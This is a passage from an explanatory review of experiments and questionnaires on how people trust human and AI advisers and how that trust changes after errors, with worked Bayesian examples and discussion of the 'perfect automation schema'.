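Each participant had one adviser, whose advice was perfect in the first phase, imperfect in the second and perfect again in the third, so the researchers could follow each participant's trust before, during and after the failure. The article appeared online in August 2023 and in print a year later. Its abstract gives the order of the three advisers but not the size of the gaps between them, the number of participants, the accuracy of the imperfect advice or exactly when it failed.

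| Measure | AI compared with expert | AI compared with novice | Change across the three phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust attitude | Lower | Higher | Fell after failure, then recovered |
| Perceived reliability | Lower | Higher | Fell after failure, then recovered |
| Trust behaviour | No difference reported | No difference reported | Fell after failure, then recovered |

This ranking can account for both sets of earlier results, since people will favour the AI when a study compares it with a novice and the human when a study compares it with an expert. In 1997, long before most people had used anything called AI, Lerch and colleagues found a similar order for an expert system.

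The ratings of perceived reliability also go further than those in the loan task, because participants thought the expert was more accurate than the AI as well as trusting the expert more. This contradicts the claim that people expect less of a human than of a machine doing the same job, at least when the human is an expert. In the luggage study, participants rated the machine as more reliable than even a human expert, but the expert machine in that study was a proven scanner, whereas the label "AI" doesn't indicate how well a particular system has performed.

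Forgiveness did not differ between the three advisers. People therefore lost and regained trust in the AI much as they did in the two humans, which is evidence against the claim that people lose more trust in machines than in humans after an error. It is hard to say how strong this evidence is without knowing how large a difference the experiment could have detected.

The group calls this pattern the imperfect automation schema. The glossary definition by Rieger and colleagues first compares AI with human advisers in general, then with human experts. Only the comparison with experts fits the X-ray results, because people trusted the AI more than the novice.

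The name "imperfect automation schema" also suggests that people believe machines are flawed, but a ranking cannot establish that. Participants would produce the same ranking if they expected 99 per cent accuracy from the expert, 97 per cent from the AI and 80 per cent from the novice, and many people would call 97 per cent nearly perfect. It is safer to use the term to describe how people rank advisers than to explain why.

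### Newer experiments with X-rays

Participants in the 2022 experiments answered before ChatGPT was released, and the later X-ray experiment appeared less than a year after the release. People who now use AI every day may have different attitudes. It is hard to find recent detection experiments that compare AI and human labels while holding accuracy and expertise constant.

The closest study is by van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*. In each of two experiments, 46 people looked for broken bones in 196 X-ray images of hands, arms, legs and feet. They saw every image twice, once with advice from an "AI" and once with advice from humans, and pressed a key to agree or disagree. The humans were other participants in the first experiment and trained radiologists in the second. A coding error made the human advice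 in the first experiment slightly more accurate than the AI advice (67 per cent and 64 per cent). In the second, both sources were right 60 per cent of the time.

People took longer to respond to advice labelled AI, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. The label did not affect how often they agreed with the advice in the first experiment. In the second, they agreed with the radiologists slightly more often than with the AI (92 per cent against 88 per cent), but only when the image showed no fracture and the advice was correct.

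To explain the delay, van Maanen and colleagues used a model in which evidence for "agree" and "disagree" builds up until one of them reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes a person slower and more careful. In the model, the threshold was higher for AI advice, while evidence built up at the same rate for both labels. They concluded that the delay came from greater caution with AI, not from a belief that it was less reliable.

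The evidence for a higher threshold is much stronger in the first experiment. There, the probability that the threshold was higher for AI ranged from 82 to 99 per cent, depending on whether the advice was right and whether the participant agreed with it. In the second experiment it ranged from 31 to 83 per cent. A probability of 50 per cent would mean no difference. The researchers also advertised the task as a job to validate AI in image recognition, which may have encouraged people to check the AI's answers more carefully.

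Still, the perfect automation schema would predict the opposite of these results. A person who thinks an AI is nearly always right has little reason to study the image, so she should agree with it quickly and often.

The label may have had little effect on agreement because people gave the advice little weight. In the first experiment, they agreed with 82 per cent of the correct advice and 26 per cent of the wrong advice. Someone who judged 82 per cent of the images correctly and ignored the advice would have agreed with 18 per cent of the wrong advice, only 8 percentage points less. The researchers had chosen the fractures that were easiest to see, so participants needed little help. Easy images would also have made the adviser's mistakes easier to notice, and participants may have wondered why a group of trained radiologists missed so many obvious fractures.

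The design doesn't match the two sources on expertise either, because "AI" could mean a prototype or a system that hospitals use every day. An experimenter could fix this by telling participants that the AI and the radiologists had scored equally well on the same images. A first phase with only correct advice would also show how people treat the AI before they see it fail.

Professionals respond to the AI label in different ways. In one experiment, 265 physicians read chest X-rays with advice that human experts had written, some of it wrong. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as AI, but physicians from internal and emergency medicine did not. Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate under either label. AuntMinnie's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a follow-up with 223 physicians and eight X-rays, in which the advice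 was again labelled as coming from an AI or a human radiologist. This time the physicians' diagnoses were more accurate when the advice was labelled as AI. Evidently, people can have a low opinion of AI advice and still use it well.

### AI labels outside detection tasks

In newer experiments on other tasks, people's stated views of AI also differ from how they use its advice. Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, asked 273 people to estimate teams' chances of winning matches at the 2024 Olympic Games. For some matches, participants first saw a probability labelled as an estimate from an AI or an expert. The researchers had produced all of these figures themselves by shifting realistic probabilities, based on betting odds, up or down. The high and low versions were about 15 percentage points apart.

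Seeing a high estimate instead of a low one raised people's estimates by about 5.4 points when it was labelled AI and by 4.1 points when it was labelled expert. The difference between the labels was not statistically significant. Participants were slightly more confident in their answers (by 0.1 on a six-point scale) after seeing an AI estimate. But when asked at the end which source had helped most, 29 per cent chose the expert and 17 per cent the AI. About half said neither had helped, though their estimates had also moved towards the figures they saw.

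The advice was equally accurate under both labels, but the comparison was again between an "expert" and an AI of unspecified quality. The experiment provides no evidence that people discount AI forecasts. It also doesn't suggest that people consider those forecasts nearly perfect, since participants moved their own estimates only about a third of the way toward the AI's figures. The article appeared in 2026, but the researchers collected the answers in July 2024, so even this evidence is more than two years old.

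A similar mismatch appears among teachers. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh grade if they thought it came from an AI rather than a human. That could reflect a belief that machines are accurate, but a teacher might also see a harsh machine as impartial and a harsh colleague as unkind.

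Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates two reasons for rejecting an algorithm. People may think it less able, or they may simply dislike choosing it. In her online experiment, participants evaluated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had produced them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers.

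People tend to trust health advice more when it carries a human label. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice more credible when it supposedly came from a licensed nurse than from an AI. But the source mattered less than whether the advice seemed intuitive. This is a problem for any experiment that tests the schema with obviously wrong advice, because people may reject such advice for its content before they consider who gave it.

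An AI label can also do worse than a non-expert human label. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, people discussed a conspiracy belief with a chatbot. Some knew it was an AI, while others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Compared with a control group, confidence in the belief fell by about 14 percentage points under the human labels and about 8 under the AI label. The chatbot had the same instructions in each case, but the conversations could differ, and the main analysis left out 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human. None of the supposed humans was a medical expert, so the X-ray experiment's ranking of AI above a novice may not extend to persuasion. People might listen to a student because they feel understood, even if they would trust an AI more to read an X-ray.

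## Does an error cost a machine more trust than a human?

In the Berlin group's three-phase X-ray experiment, trust in the AI fell and recovered much as trust in the two humans did, although many researchers had expected people to treat the machine more harshly. People who simply learn from experience will often lose more trust in a machine than in a human after the same errors. The stronger version of the claim about errors is that the machine ends up less trusted than the human, and learning from experience alone usually doesn't produce that result.

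Take the Fort Sill students' expectations again, 93 per cent accuracy for the detector and 77 per cent for the previous participant. Suppose a student's opinion of either aid carries the weight of only 20 past trials, with 18.6 correct answers from the detector or 15.4 from the person. She then watches the aid make five errors in 20 new trials:

Machine: (18.6 + 15) / 40 = 84 per cent

Human: (15.4 + 15) / 40 = 76 per cent

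Her estimate falls by nine points for the machine and by one for the human, because she expected about five errors in 20 from the human but far fewer from the machine. Her estimate for the machine is still eight points higher. She can reach these estimates without believing that machines are perfect.

More errors of the same kind would not put the machine behind the human. If the initial opinion of each aid carries the weight of m past trials, and both aids have the same record over n new ones, the machine's lead shrinks to m/(m + n) of its original size, which is always above zero. With m = 20, a lead of 16 points falls to 8 after 20 trials and to about 1.5 after 200.

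The result depends on the two opinions having equal weight. A student who has known people all her life but has never seen a contrast detector might give her opinion of people the weight of 100 trials and her opinion of the detector the weight of five. If each aid then made ten errors in 20 trials, she would expect about 59 per cent accuracy from the machine and 72.5 per cent from the human. She could therefore end up trusting the machine less just because she was less sure of her initial opinion of it. Experimenters could check for this by asking participants how confident they are in their estimates.

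### A machine that works or is faulty

The perfect automation schema is supposed to explain a much more sudden loss of trust, which requires something like the all-or-nothing belief described earlier. Suppose a person thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the machine works and is right 99 per cent of the time, and a 10 per cent chance that it is faulty and is right half the time. She starts by expecting 94 per cent accuracy, almost the same as the students did.

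The probability that the machine works but gets its first answer wrong is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the probability that it is faulty and gets it wrong is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the first answer is wrong, the chance that the machine works therefore falls to 0.009/0.059, or about 15 per cent, and she expects it to be right only about 57 per cent of the time.

| Expected accuracy | Human, ordinary learning | Machine, ordinary learning | Machine, works or faulty |
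|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | 77% | 93% | 94% |
| After one trial, an error | 73% | 89% | 57% |
| After 20 trials with five errors | 76% | 84% | 50% |

In the last column, the machine falls below the human after one error. After five errors in 20 trials, the person expects the machine to do no better than chance, although it has been right 75% of the time. The two machine columns start within about a point of each other, so asking participants beforehand what accuracy they expect would not show which kind of belief they hold.

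Trust based on the all-or-nothing belief can also recover quickly. After the initial error, six correct answers in a row would bring the person's estimate back to about 95 per cent. The way trust in the AI recovered in the Berlin experiment is therefore compatible with this belief, although the similar falls in trust for all three advisers count against it.

The timing of the error also matters. In the Berlin group's 2022 experiments, the seventh recommendation was the wrong one. By then, a person with the all-or-nothing belief would be 99 per cent sure that the machine worked, and the error would lower that only to 95 per cent. It would be back up to 98 per cent when she rated her trust after the tenth recommendation.

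She might also think that a working machine can break at any time. If she gives this a 5 per cent chance before each case, six correct answers reassure her much less. Her estimate would fall from about 94 per cent to 57 after the wrong seventh recommendation, and recover only to about 76 per cent after the tenth. The 2022 results are stronger evidence against this version of the belief than against the first. A stronger test would place the same error first for some participants and seventh for others, and ask for a rating straight after it.

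### Which errors matter?

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied people who supervised a simulated system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Groups differed in how long they worked with the aid before it failed and in whether this was its first or second failure. Failures affected trust more than correct recommendations did.

Ordinary learning would also produce that difference. If a student expects a machine to be 93 per cent accurate, and gives that expectation the weight of 20 trials, her estimate falls by 4.4 points after an error but rises by only 0.3 points after a correct answer, because she already expected the machine to be right. If she expects 77 per cent accuracy from a human, with the same weight, her estimate falls by 3.7 points after an error and rises by 1.1 after a correct answer. Errors should weigh more than successes for any adviser whom people expect to be right most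 of the time.

Two target-detection experiments support Madhavan's remark about "easy" errors. In the first, an automated aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, the aid missed targets for some participants and gave false alarms for others, again on either easy or difficult trials. In both experiments, participants whose aid made easy errors trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

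One reason may be that people are more likely to notice an aid's errors on easy slides. A participant who cannot find the soldier in a slide cannot know that the aid has missed him too, unless someone tells her. If she overlooks most of the aid's errors on difficult slides, she will think it more accurate than it is, but she will still count every error it makes on easy ones.

An error on an easy image may also seem to be stronger evidence that the machine is faulty. Suppose a participant thinks that a working aid errs on 10 per cent of difficult images but only one in 1,000 easy images, while a faulty aid errs on half of the images of either kind. She begins 90 per cent sure that her aid works. One error on a difficult image lowers this to 64 per cent, whereas one error on an easy image lowers it to less than 2 per cent.

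That inference is sound only if the same images are easy for machines and people. A contrast detector might miss a soldier standing in plain view against a background of the same brightness, yet pick out a hidden one whose sleeve catches the light. A participant who ignored the detector on difficult slides because of the first error would then lose its help on slides where it was accurate. Since the experiments used only an automated aid, they cannot show whether people would judge a colleague who missed the same soldier as harshly, or might excuse the miss as a momentary lapse.

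In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three further studies with Cameron University students and the Fort Sill slides to examine the effect of seeing an aid make errors. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err. Hiding the aid's individual decisions also changed how much students relied on it, which suggests they were reacting to particular mistakes as well as to its overall record.

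An explanation could work by giving students a third possibility besides "works" and "faulty". A student who learns that certain shadows can fool the detector can see it as a sound machine with a known weakness. Suppose she thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, a 45 per cent chance that it is right 90 per cent of the time, and a 10 per cent chance that it is faulty and right half the time. One error then lowers the accuracy she expects from 90 per cent to 70. That is still a large drop, but much smaller than the fall from 94 to 57 without the third possibility.

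The explanation also raised trust and dependence when they were unwarranted, so students did not use it only to correct an unfair judgment of the aid. Some may have taken a reason for the errors as a sign that the aid was good, which is a mistake if the reason applies to a large share of the slides.

### Bad advice in forecasting

An experiment can directly compare how much trust humans and machines lose through errors only if both give equally bad advice. In *Understanding algorithm aversion*, Prahl and Van Swol (2017) made this comparison with a forecasting task. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice, especially compared with a human's. They did not find that people generally used human advice more, but after bad advice, people reduced their use of automated advice significantly more than their use of human advice.

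This is some of the best evidence for an extra penalty on machines. If people used the two sources about equally at first, a steeper fall for the machine would leave it below the human, as the stronger prediction requires. Ordinary learning from equal expectations would produce equal falls. But finding no difference in use does not show that use was equal, and people who used both sources equally may still have expected the machine to be more accurate. They could have been slow to act on that expectation, as participants in detection tasks often are.

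An all-or-nothing belief about machines is also odd in forecasting. A scanner's report on a bag is right or wrong, but almost every sales forecast misses by some amount, and a good forecaster will sometimes miss by a lot. One bad forecast is therefore weak evidence that the machine is broken. People who reject an algorithm after one bad forecast may think a forecasting program should be exact, or they may have some other reason to react more strongly to its errors than to a person's.

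People may, for instance, expect a machine to repeat its mistakes. Prahl (2018), in *Mortal Versus Machine*, a dissertation that includes the 2017 study, suggests that people see an automated adviser's error as a sign of similar errors to come because they assume that its programming cannot adjust. A human adviser could notice the mistake and do better next time. In another advice experiment, people relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers, but differently on familiar ones that had erred. Showing people that the adviser could learn offset the effect of familiarity. This supports the idea that people worry about repeated mistakes, which they can do without ever having thought that the machine was nearly perfect.

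A second experiment in the dissertation tested what happens when one adviser replaces another. Participants made ten forecasts with a human or automated adviser, rated that adviser, and then made ten more with a new adviser of the same or the other kind. An automated adviser that replaced a human had more influence at first than one that replaced another automated adviser, but less influence after bad advice. Participants also rated the quality of its advice lower.

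Both groups were using an automated adviser by then, so the word "automated" alone cannot account for the difference. Prahl proposes that a fallible human makes people more aware of the perfection they expect from the machine that follows. That would fit the schema if the schema's strength depends on what people have just compared the machine with. It would also fit a more modest expectation that the new machine should at least do better than the person it replaced.

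To explain why people punish errors by machines, Prahl draws on expectancy violations theory, which Judee Burgoon and colleagues first developed to explain reactions to nonverbal behaviour. According to the theory, unexpected behaviour changes our opinion of someone more than expected behaviour does, for better or worse. In one study that Prahl cites, people could discount a first bad surprise because it only made them uncertain, but a second confirmed their negative view. If the same holds for machines, the second error should damage trust more than the first. If people hold the all-or-nothing belief, the first should do more damage. In the earlier example, a first error lowers trust by 37 points and a second, straight after it, by only about seven. An experiment could test the two explanations by asking for a trust rating after each of two early errors.

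### Does a more humanlike machine keep trust longer?

If people forgive humans more readily than machines, they might also be more forgiving of humanlike machines. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) tested this in three experiments in which a computer, an avatar or a human gave advice that gradually became less reliable. Trust declined less when the agent was more humanlike, and greater uncertainty made this effect larger. The differences between agents largely disappeared when the agents also tried to repair trust as a person might.

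This appears to show that people withdraw trust from plain machines faster. Whether it supports the schema depends on how much people trusted each agent at the start, because if they trusted the computer more, learning alone would make their trust fall more steeply. A fixed belief about machines less easily explains why the differences disappeared. Trust seems to have depended on how the agent behaved after a failure as well as on what kind of agent it was.

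Users can also trust an adviser for too long. If it has become unreliable, a user who keeps following it because it has a face will make more mistakes than one who stops.

A later replication gave much weaker support. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, asked 60 people to guess the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. Each participant worked with all four. For each word, participants guessed alone, saw the recommendation, rated their trust and gave a final answer. The share of correct recommendations fell from 100 per cent to 67.5, then 50 and finally zero. The decline in trust differed between agents, but there was little evidence that any of them, including the human, kept trust better as its advice worsened.

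If the words were spread evenly, participants saw only six words with each agent at each level of accuracy, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Seeing all four agents fail in the same way may also have made their appearance seem irrelevant. But people guessing at foreign words are often unsure, and uncertainty was expected to make the effect larger.

*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* compared a realistic picture of a humanoid robot with a picture of a robot's camera eye. It started from the premise that appearance might change how trustworthy a system seems but should not change how well people use its advice, because a face gives no information about reliability. As the title indicates, useful communication helped people match their trust to the system's accuracy, but humanlike appearance did not.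 People may therefore say they trust a humanlike agent more without following its advice any differently.

### Robots and human teammates

Prahl described the perfect automation schema in 2018 as "a well-established and robust effect". Experiments with robots have since given reason to doubt this.

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, sent participants on a simulated military mission with a virtual human or a robot as a partner, which led the way and warned of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly taken the faster, riskier route. Participants rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity several times. Explaining the failure to detect the threat repaired all three ratings, while explaining the choice of route repaired only ability. The results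 did not differ between the human and the robot.

Failing to detect a threat is much like a scanner missing a knife, so the schema should have applied. But the robot explained its mistake, which a scanner does not do, and the explanations may have made the two partners seem more alike. De Visser and colleagues had also found that efforts to repair trust largely removed the differences between agents. Kox and colleagues review several earlier experiments in which trust fell more steeply for machinelike agents, but also more recent ones in which people initially expected no more of the machine than of the human, or even overestimated the human.

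People can lose more trust in a human than in a machine when they trusted the human more to begin with. In another experiment, participants initially trusted a robot teammate less than a human one. After a mistake, trust in the human fell more sharply and did not fully recover, while trust in the robot returned to its initial level. The researchers had expected the opposite based on the perfect automation schema, but a larger fall for the human would be expected from ordinary learning when people start with higher expectations of the human.

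The luggage experiment is harder to explain by ordinary learning. Before use, participants rated the expert machine as more reliable than the expert human, but poor advice led them to depend on the machine less than on the human. Ordinary learning could produce that reversal only if they had been less certain of their initial rating of the machine than of their rating of the human.

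## Do some people hold the schema more strongly than others?

Suppose trust in a "machine" falls by an average of ten points out of 100 after an error. Every participant may have lost ten points, or one in five may have lost 50 while the rest lost nothing. In the second case, a few people hold something like the perfect automation schema and most don't, but the group average would be the same. To tell the cases apart, researchers need to measure each person's beliefs about machines before the aid makes a mistake, then see whose trust falls most.

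Merritt, Unnerstall, Lee and Huber published the first questionnaire for measuring how strongly people hold the schema in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*. Respondents rate ten statements about automated systems from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements express high expectations, for example that people can rely on automated systems to decide correctly every time. Others express all-or-none thinking, for example that a system must be broken if it makes a mistake.

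If a single schema underlies both kinds of statement, people who agree with one kind should tend to agree with the other. The researchers checked this with factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that rise and fall together. The answers formed the two expected groups, but the correlation between them (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one) was only 0.05 in one sample and 0.38 in the other. In the first sample, people's expectations of machines were almost unrelated to whether they thought a machine that errs is broken.

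Participants then worked with imperfect automated aids and reported their trust. Those who scored higher on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after the aids made errors, while those with higher expectations did not. Merritt and her co-authors concluded that all-or-none thinking may be the better measure of the schema, and that the two sets of statements probably measure separate things.

This agrees with the working-or-faulty model, in which one error can destroy trust because of what the person takes it to mean. The lack of a detectable effect of expectations is more surprising, because people who learn from experience in the ordinary way should lose more trust if they start with higher expectations. Perhaps people's agreement with general statements about automation poorly predicts what they expect of the aid they are using.

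### How many people agree with the statements?

In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, 475 online respondents answered the same questionnaire. Their average score was 2.65 for high expectations and 2.70 for all-or-none thinking, both on the "disagree" side of the midpoint, 3. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about 30 per cent of respondents were above the midpoint on expectations, 34 per cent on all-or-none thinking and 16 per cent on both, so by this measure most did not hold the full schema.

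However, the statements are extreme. Someone who expects a machine to be right 93 per cent of the time should disagree that it is always right. Low scores are therefore evidence against a widespread belief that machines are perfect, but many people may still believe that machines are very good.

The questionnaire also worked less well in this sample. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer items that are supposed to measure the same thing, was 0.69 for expectations and 0.64 for all-or-none thinking. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. The two-factor model fitted badly, and the correlation between the factors was 0.60, much higher than in either of the 2015 samples.

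Some of that correlation may come from people who agree with almost anything. Questionnaires usually include reverse-worded items, where agreement lowers the score, to offset this. The researchers, like the 2015 team, dropped these items because they performed so poorly. But habitual agreement can't be the whole explanation, since it should also have raised the correlation in 2015.

Inconsistent items also make real effects harder to detect. With an alpha of 0.64, a true correlation of 0.40 between all-or-none thinking and a perfectly measured outcome would appear as about 0.32, which a small study could easily miss.

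Despite these problems, the two sets of statements related quite differently to other attitudes. The table gives their correlations in the sample of 475.

| | High expectations | All-or-none thinking |
|---|---|---|
| General tendency to trust machines | 0.35 | −0.04 |
| Willingness to hand tasks to automation when busy | 0.25 | −0.02 |
| Belief that monitoring automation is unnecessary | 0.26 | 0.05 |
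| How often they would check automation in imagined situations | −0.25 | −0.09 |

People with high expectations tended to trust machines and said they would check them less often, for instance when riding in a self-driving car. All-or-none thinkers were no more trusting than other people, and their answers about checking hardly differed.

These results suggest that misuse and disuse stem from two beliefs rather than a single schema. High expectations go with the lax checking that leads to misuse, while all-or-none thinking goes with the loss of trust that leads to disuse. One person can hold both beliefs, but many hold only one. The evidence on checking is weaker than the evidence on trust because it comes from respondents who only imagined the situations and faced no risk of an accident.

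### Robots and fighter pilots

Three other studies led to the opposite conclusion about which half of the questionnaire matters. In two, participants worked with a robot in a simulator. The third surveyed F-16 pilots about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which is meant to stop the aircraft from flying into the ground. In all three, people with higher expectations of automation trusted the machine more, while all-or-none thinking had no such relationship with trust. The researchers recommended using high expectations to measure the schema.

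The pilots are an especially valuable sample because they were judging a real system on which their lives might depend. But the disagreement with the 2015 studies is smaller than it looks, because how much people trust a machine is different from how much trust they lose when it errs. A pilot with high expectations may trust the system more throughout, while a pilot who thinks in all-or-none terms may trust it as much as his colleagues do until it fails, and then lose more trust than they do.

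High expectations are also a less distinctive predictor. They predict that people will think well of a particular machine, but so would a general tendency to trust machines. The perfect automation schema differs from ordinary optimism about technology in its claim that an error destroys trust, and only all-or-none thinking has predicted that loss of trust.

A later experiment, *Trust in the Danger Zone* (Lin, Panganiban and colleagues, 2022), complicates this division. In it, 118 students travelled through a simulated city with a robot that used artificial intelligence to judge whether each of 24 scenes was threatening. The robot explained its verdicts to half of the students by citing physical evidence, such as traces of chemicals, and to the other half by citing signs of people's emotions and intentions. After each scene, students rated their confidence in the robot's verdict and how likely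 they were to act on its recommendation.

All-or-none thinking was among the most robust predictors of lower trust, although nobody told the students whether the robot was right. They may have inferred errors, because the robot called one scene safe despite its many danger signs and another threatening despite its having few. Students generally trusted the robot more when its verdict matched what they could see. A student who believes that one mistake means a machine is broken could have stopped trusting the robot after either scene, or could have distrusted it from the start. Lin and colleagues averaged the ratings over all the scenes, so the correlation with trust does not distinguish between these possibilities. Comparing each student's ratings just before and just after the first obvious mismatch would distinguish between them.

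The students' attitudes towards machines predicted trust mainly when the robot was judging people's emotions and intentions, and only weakly when it relied on physical evidence. If the questionnaire measured a belief about machines as a class, it should have predicted trust at least as well for a robot that detects chemicals, which is closer to what most people think of as automation. But the experiment was small for this comparison. The researchers calculated that a group of 59 students gave them only a 65 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3.

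### Do later studies measure the same belief?

Gibson, Capiola and colleagues updated the scale because the original had poor internal consistency. Their version was more reliable, but it was only about as good as the original at predicting how trustworthy people found a system, whether they intended to rely on it and whether they endorsed its use. None of these outcomes measures how trust changes after an error, so the comparison does not show which scale better captures the most distinctive part of the schema.

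They also describe the second half of the schema as low forgiveness after a system fails. This is close to all-or-none thinking, but it is a lasting reaction to errors rather than a belief about what they mean. A person may believe that a scanner that misses a knife must be broken, then trust it again the next day once it has been repaired. Another may think the scanner works as designed and still never trust it again.

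Other researchers have applied the questionnaire to different decisions. In *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust in Autonomous Security Robots*, Lyons, Nam and colleagues (2020) showed 316 people a two-minute video of a robot that could harm humans, then asked whether they trusted it and wanted such robots in public or military use. A person could think the robot would never misidentify an intruder and still not want it to carry a weapon. In *Expectations of bank automation*, Carretta, Cucinelli and colleagues surveyed about 500 Italians to study how the schema relates to the performance they expect from a bank's automated systems compared with its employees. That outcome is closer to the original theory because it compares automation with humans.

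The largest departure is *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (2026), which surveyed 610 people in Italy between November 2022 and January 2024. The researchers translated six statements about high expectations and three about all-or-none thinking into Italian, then combined all nine into one score, which they interpreted as faith in AI's unquestionable authority.

A single score can give the same result for people whom the original questionnaire was designed to distinguish. For example, on the study's six-point scale, Anna gives 5 to each of the six statements about expectations and 1 to each of the three about all-or-none thinking. Bruno gives 3 to each of the first six and 5 to each of the other three. Both average 3.67, but Anna expects excellent performance and would tolerate a mistake, whereas Bruno expects less and thinks a mistake makes the system useless. After the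 AI's first error, Bruno would probably stop using it before Anna did, so it is odd to count his all-or-none answers as faith in its authority.

The combined score was only weakly related to respondents' views of AI. It correlated at 0.16 with expecting AI to make fewer errors, at 0.22 with willingness to see it replace experts and at 0.12 with following a navigation system's route over a friend's. Even the largest correlation accounts for only about 5 per cent of the differences between people. A short measure of general trust in automation correlated slightly more strongly with all three. The statements referred to "automated systems", so respondents may have had a different technology in mind when they answered the questions about AI.

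### Combining the questionnaire with labels

The statements on the questionnaire concern only machines. A respondent who expects perfection from a scanner may expect it from a surgeon too, and someone who writes off a machine after one mistake may do the same to a colleague. The link between all-or-none thinking and lost trust, found with automated aids, therefore doesn't show that people judge machines by a special standard. For that, researchers would have to give the questionnaire to participants in a label experiment and fit an equation such as this:

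Change in trust after an error = a + b·A + c·M + d·(A × M)

A is a participant's score for all-or-none thinking, and M is 1 if she believes her adviser is a machine and 0 if she believes it is a human. The number b is the effect of all-or-none thinking on trust in the human, and d is the additional effect when the adviser is a machine. If b is −2 and d is −8, each extra point of all-or-none thinking lowers trust in the human by two points and trust in the machine by ten. If the schema is right, d should be clearly negative. If b is negative and d is close to zero, all-or-none thinking lowers trust in both advisers by about the same amount.

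Such a test could also detect an effect that is hard to see in averages because only some people show it. In the three-phase X-ray experiment by Rieger and colleagues, trust in the AI fell about as much as trust in the two humans. If 15 per cent of participants had lost an extra 40 points of trust in the AI and the rest had treated it like a human, the average extra loss would have been only six points. An experiment of ordinary size could miss that difference between groups, but might still find that people with the highest all-or-none scores reacted far more strongly to the AI's errors.

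The theory may also require both beliefs at once. A person who thinks that machines either work or are broken, and that half of them are broken, has little trust to lose. Trust should fall most sharply among people who score high on both halves of the questionnaire. If they make up 16 per cent of people, as estimated earlier, an experiment with 118 participants would include only about 19 of them, and only some of those would have a machine as their adviser.

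### General statements and particular aids

Even a reliable questionnaire would not show how many mistakes a person expects from the aid she is about to use. "Automated systems" could mean pocket calculators, cash machines or software that looks for camouflaged soldiers in photographs. Someone who agrees that such systems are always accurate may be thinking of the calculator and still expect the software to miss one soldier in ten. There is no way to convert a score of 2.65 out of 5 into an expected error rate, whereas the Fort Sill students estimated how many errors one particular detector would make in 200 trials.

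*Trusting Robocop*, a study of trust in a security robot, treats the schema as a stable personal trait. It also cites research showing that people's general willingness to trust matters most when they have little other information. If the same is true of the schema, the questionnaire should predict reactions to an unfamiliar aid better than reactions to one that comes with a detailed description. That would fit the luggage experiment, where describing a machine as new and unproven may have cancelled the effect of any general belief about machines.

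Researchers could test this by giving participants the questionnaire a week before the experiment, then asking them to forecast the errors of the specific aid just before they use it. The delay would help because participants who have just read that a machine that makes errors is broken may be more inclined to think so when they see one. If all-or-none thinking still predicted a sharp loss of trust among people who had made the same forecast, the loss would have to come from how they interpret errors rather than from how few they expected.

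Researchers would also need to record whether participants stop following the aid. In one experiment with a medical screening task, users' personal characteristics predicted how much they said they trusted the automation, but not how much they used it.

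## Could something other than an expectation of perfection explain the results?

People may follow a machine more than a human, or give up on it sooner, without believing that machines are nearly perfect. They may be estimating how accurate a particular source is at a particular task, deferring to expertise in a human or a machine alike, or comparing the source with themselves. These explanations lead to different predictions about how much people will rely on an adviser in the first trials, after an error, and when a human and a machine have equal expertise.

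Someone who believes that machines in general rarely make mistakes should follow a new machine almost every time, whatever the task. Labeling the machine a novice should make little difference. She should prefer it to a human of equal expertise, and even to a human expert, because she expects human experts to make occasional mistakes. If she also thinks that a machine that makes a mistake must be broken, a single error should end her preference.

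Someone who estimates each source's accuracy separately might expect a scanner that looks for knives to be right 93 per cent of the time and a program that plans convoy routes to be right 60 per cent of the time. She could therefore choose either the human or the machine at first. She will treat two experts alike only if she thinks they are equally accurate. After errors, she revises her estimates in the ordinary way, so the source she rated higher usually stays higher.

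Someone who defers to expertise should follow any expert over any novice and treat a human and a machine of equal expertise alike. She may trust an expert less after an error, but her trust should fall as much for a human expert as for a machine.

If people use an adviser only when they think it is more accurate than they are, their estimate of their own accuracy acts as a threshold. Suppose a screener expects 93 per cent accuracy from the machine and 77 per cent from the human. If she thinks she is right 85 per cent of the time, she will use the machine and ignore the human. At 95 per cent she will ignore both, even though she rates the machine highly, and at 70 per cent she will use both. The label therefore affects use only among people who rate their own accuracy between those of the two advisers. A small loss of confidence can also end use altogether. For instance, if errors lower her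 estimate of the machine from 93 to 84 per cent, a screener who rates herself at 85 per cent will stop using it.

It is hard to tell whether people follow an expert because they expect accuracy or because they defer to expertise, since experts are usually more accurate. An experimenter could separate the two by describing an expert and a beginner who had each judged 75 of 100 bags correctly. People who care only about accuracy should follow both equally, while people who defer to expertise should still prefer the expert.

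### Reversing a preference by changing the description

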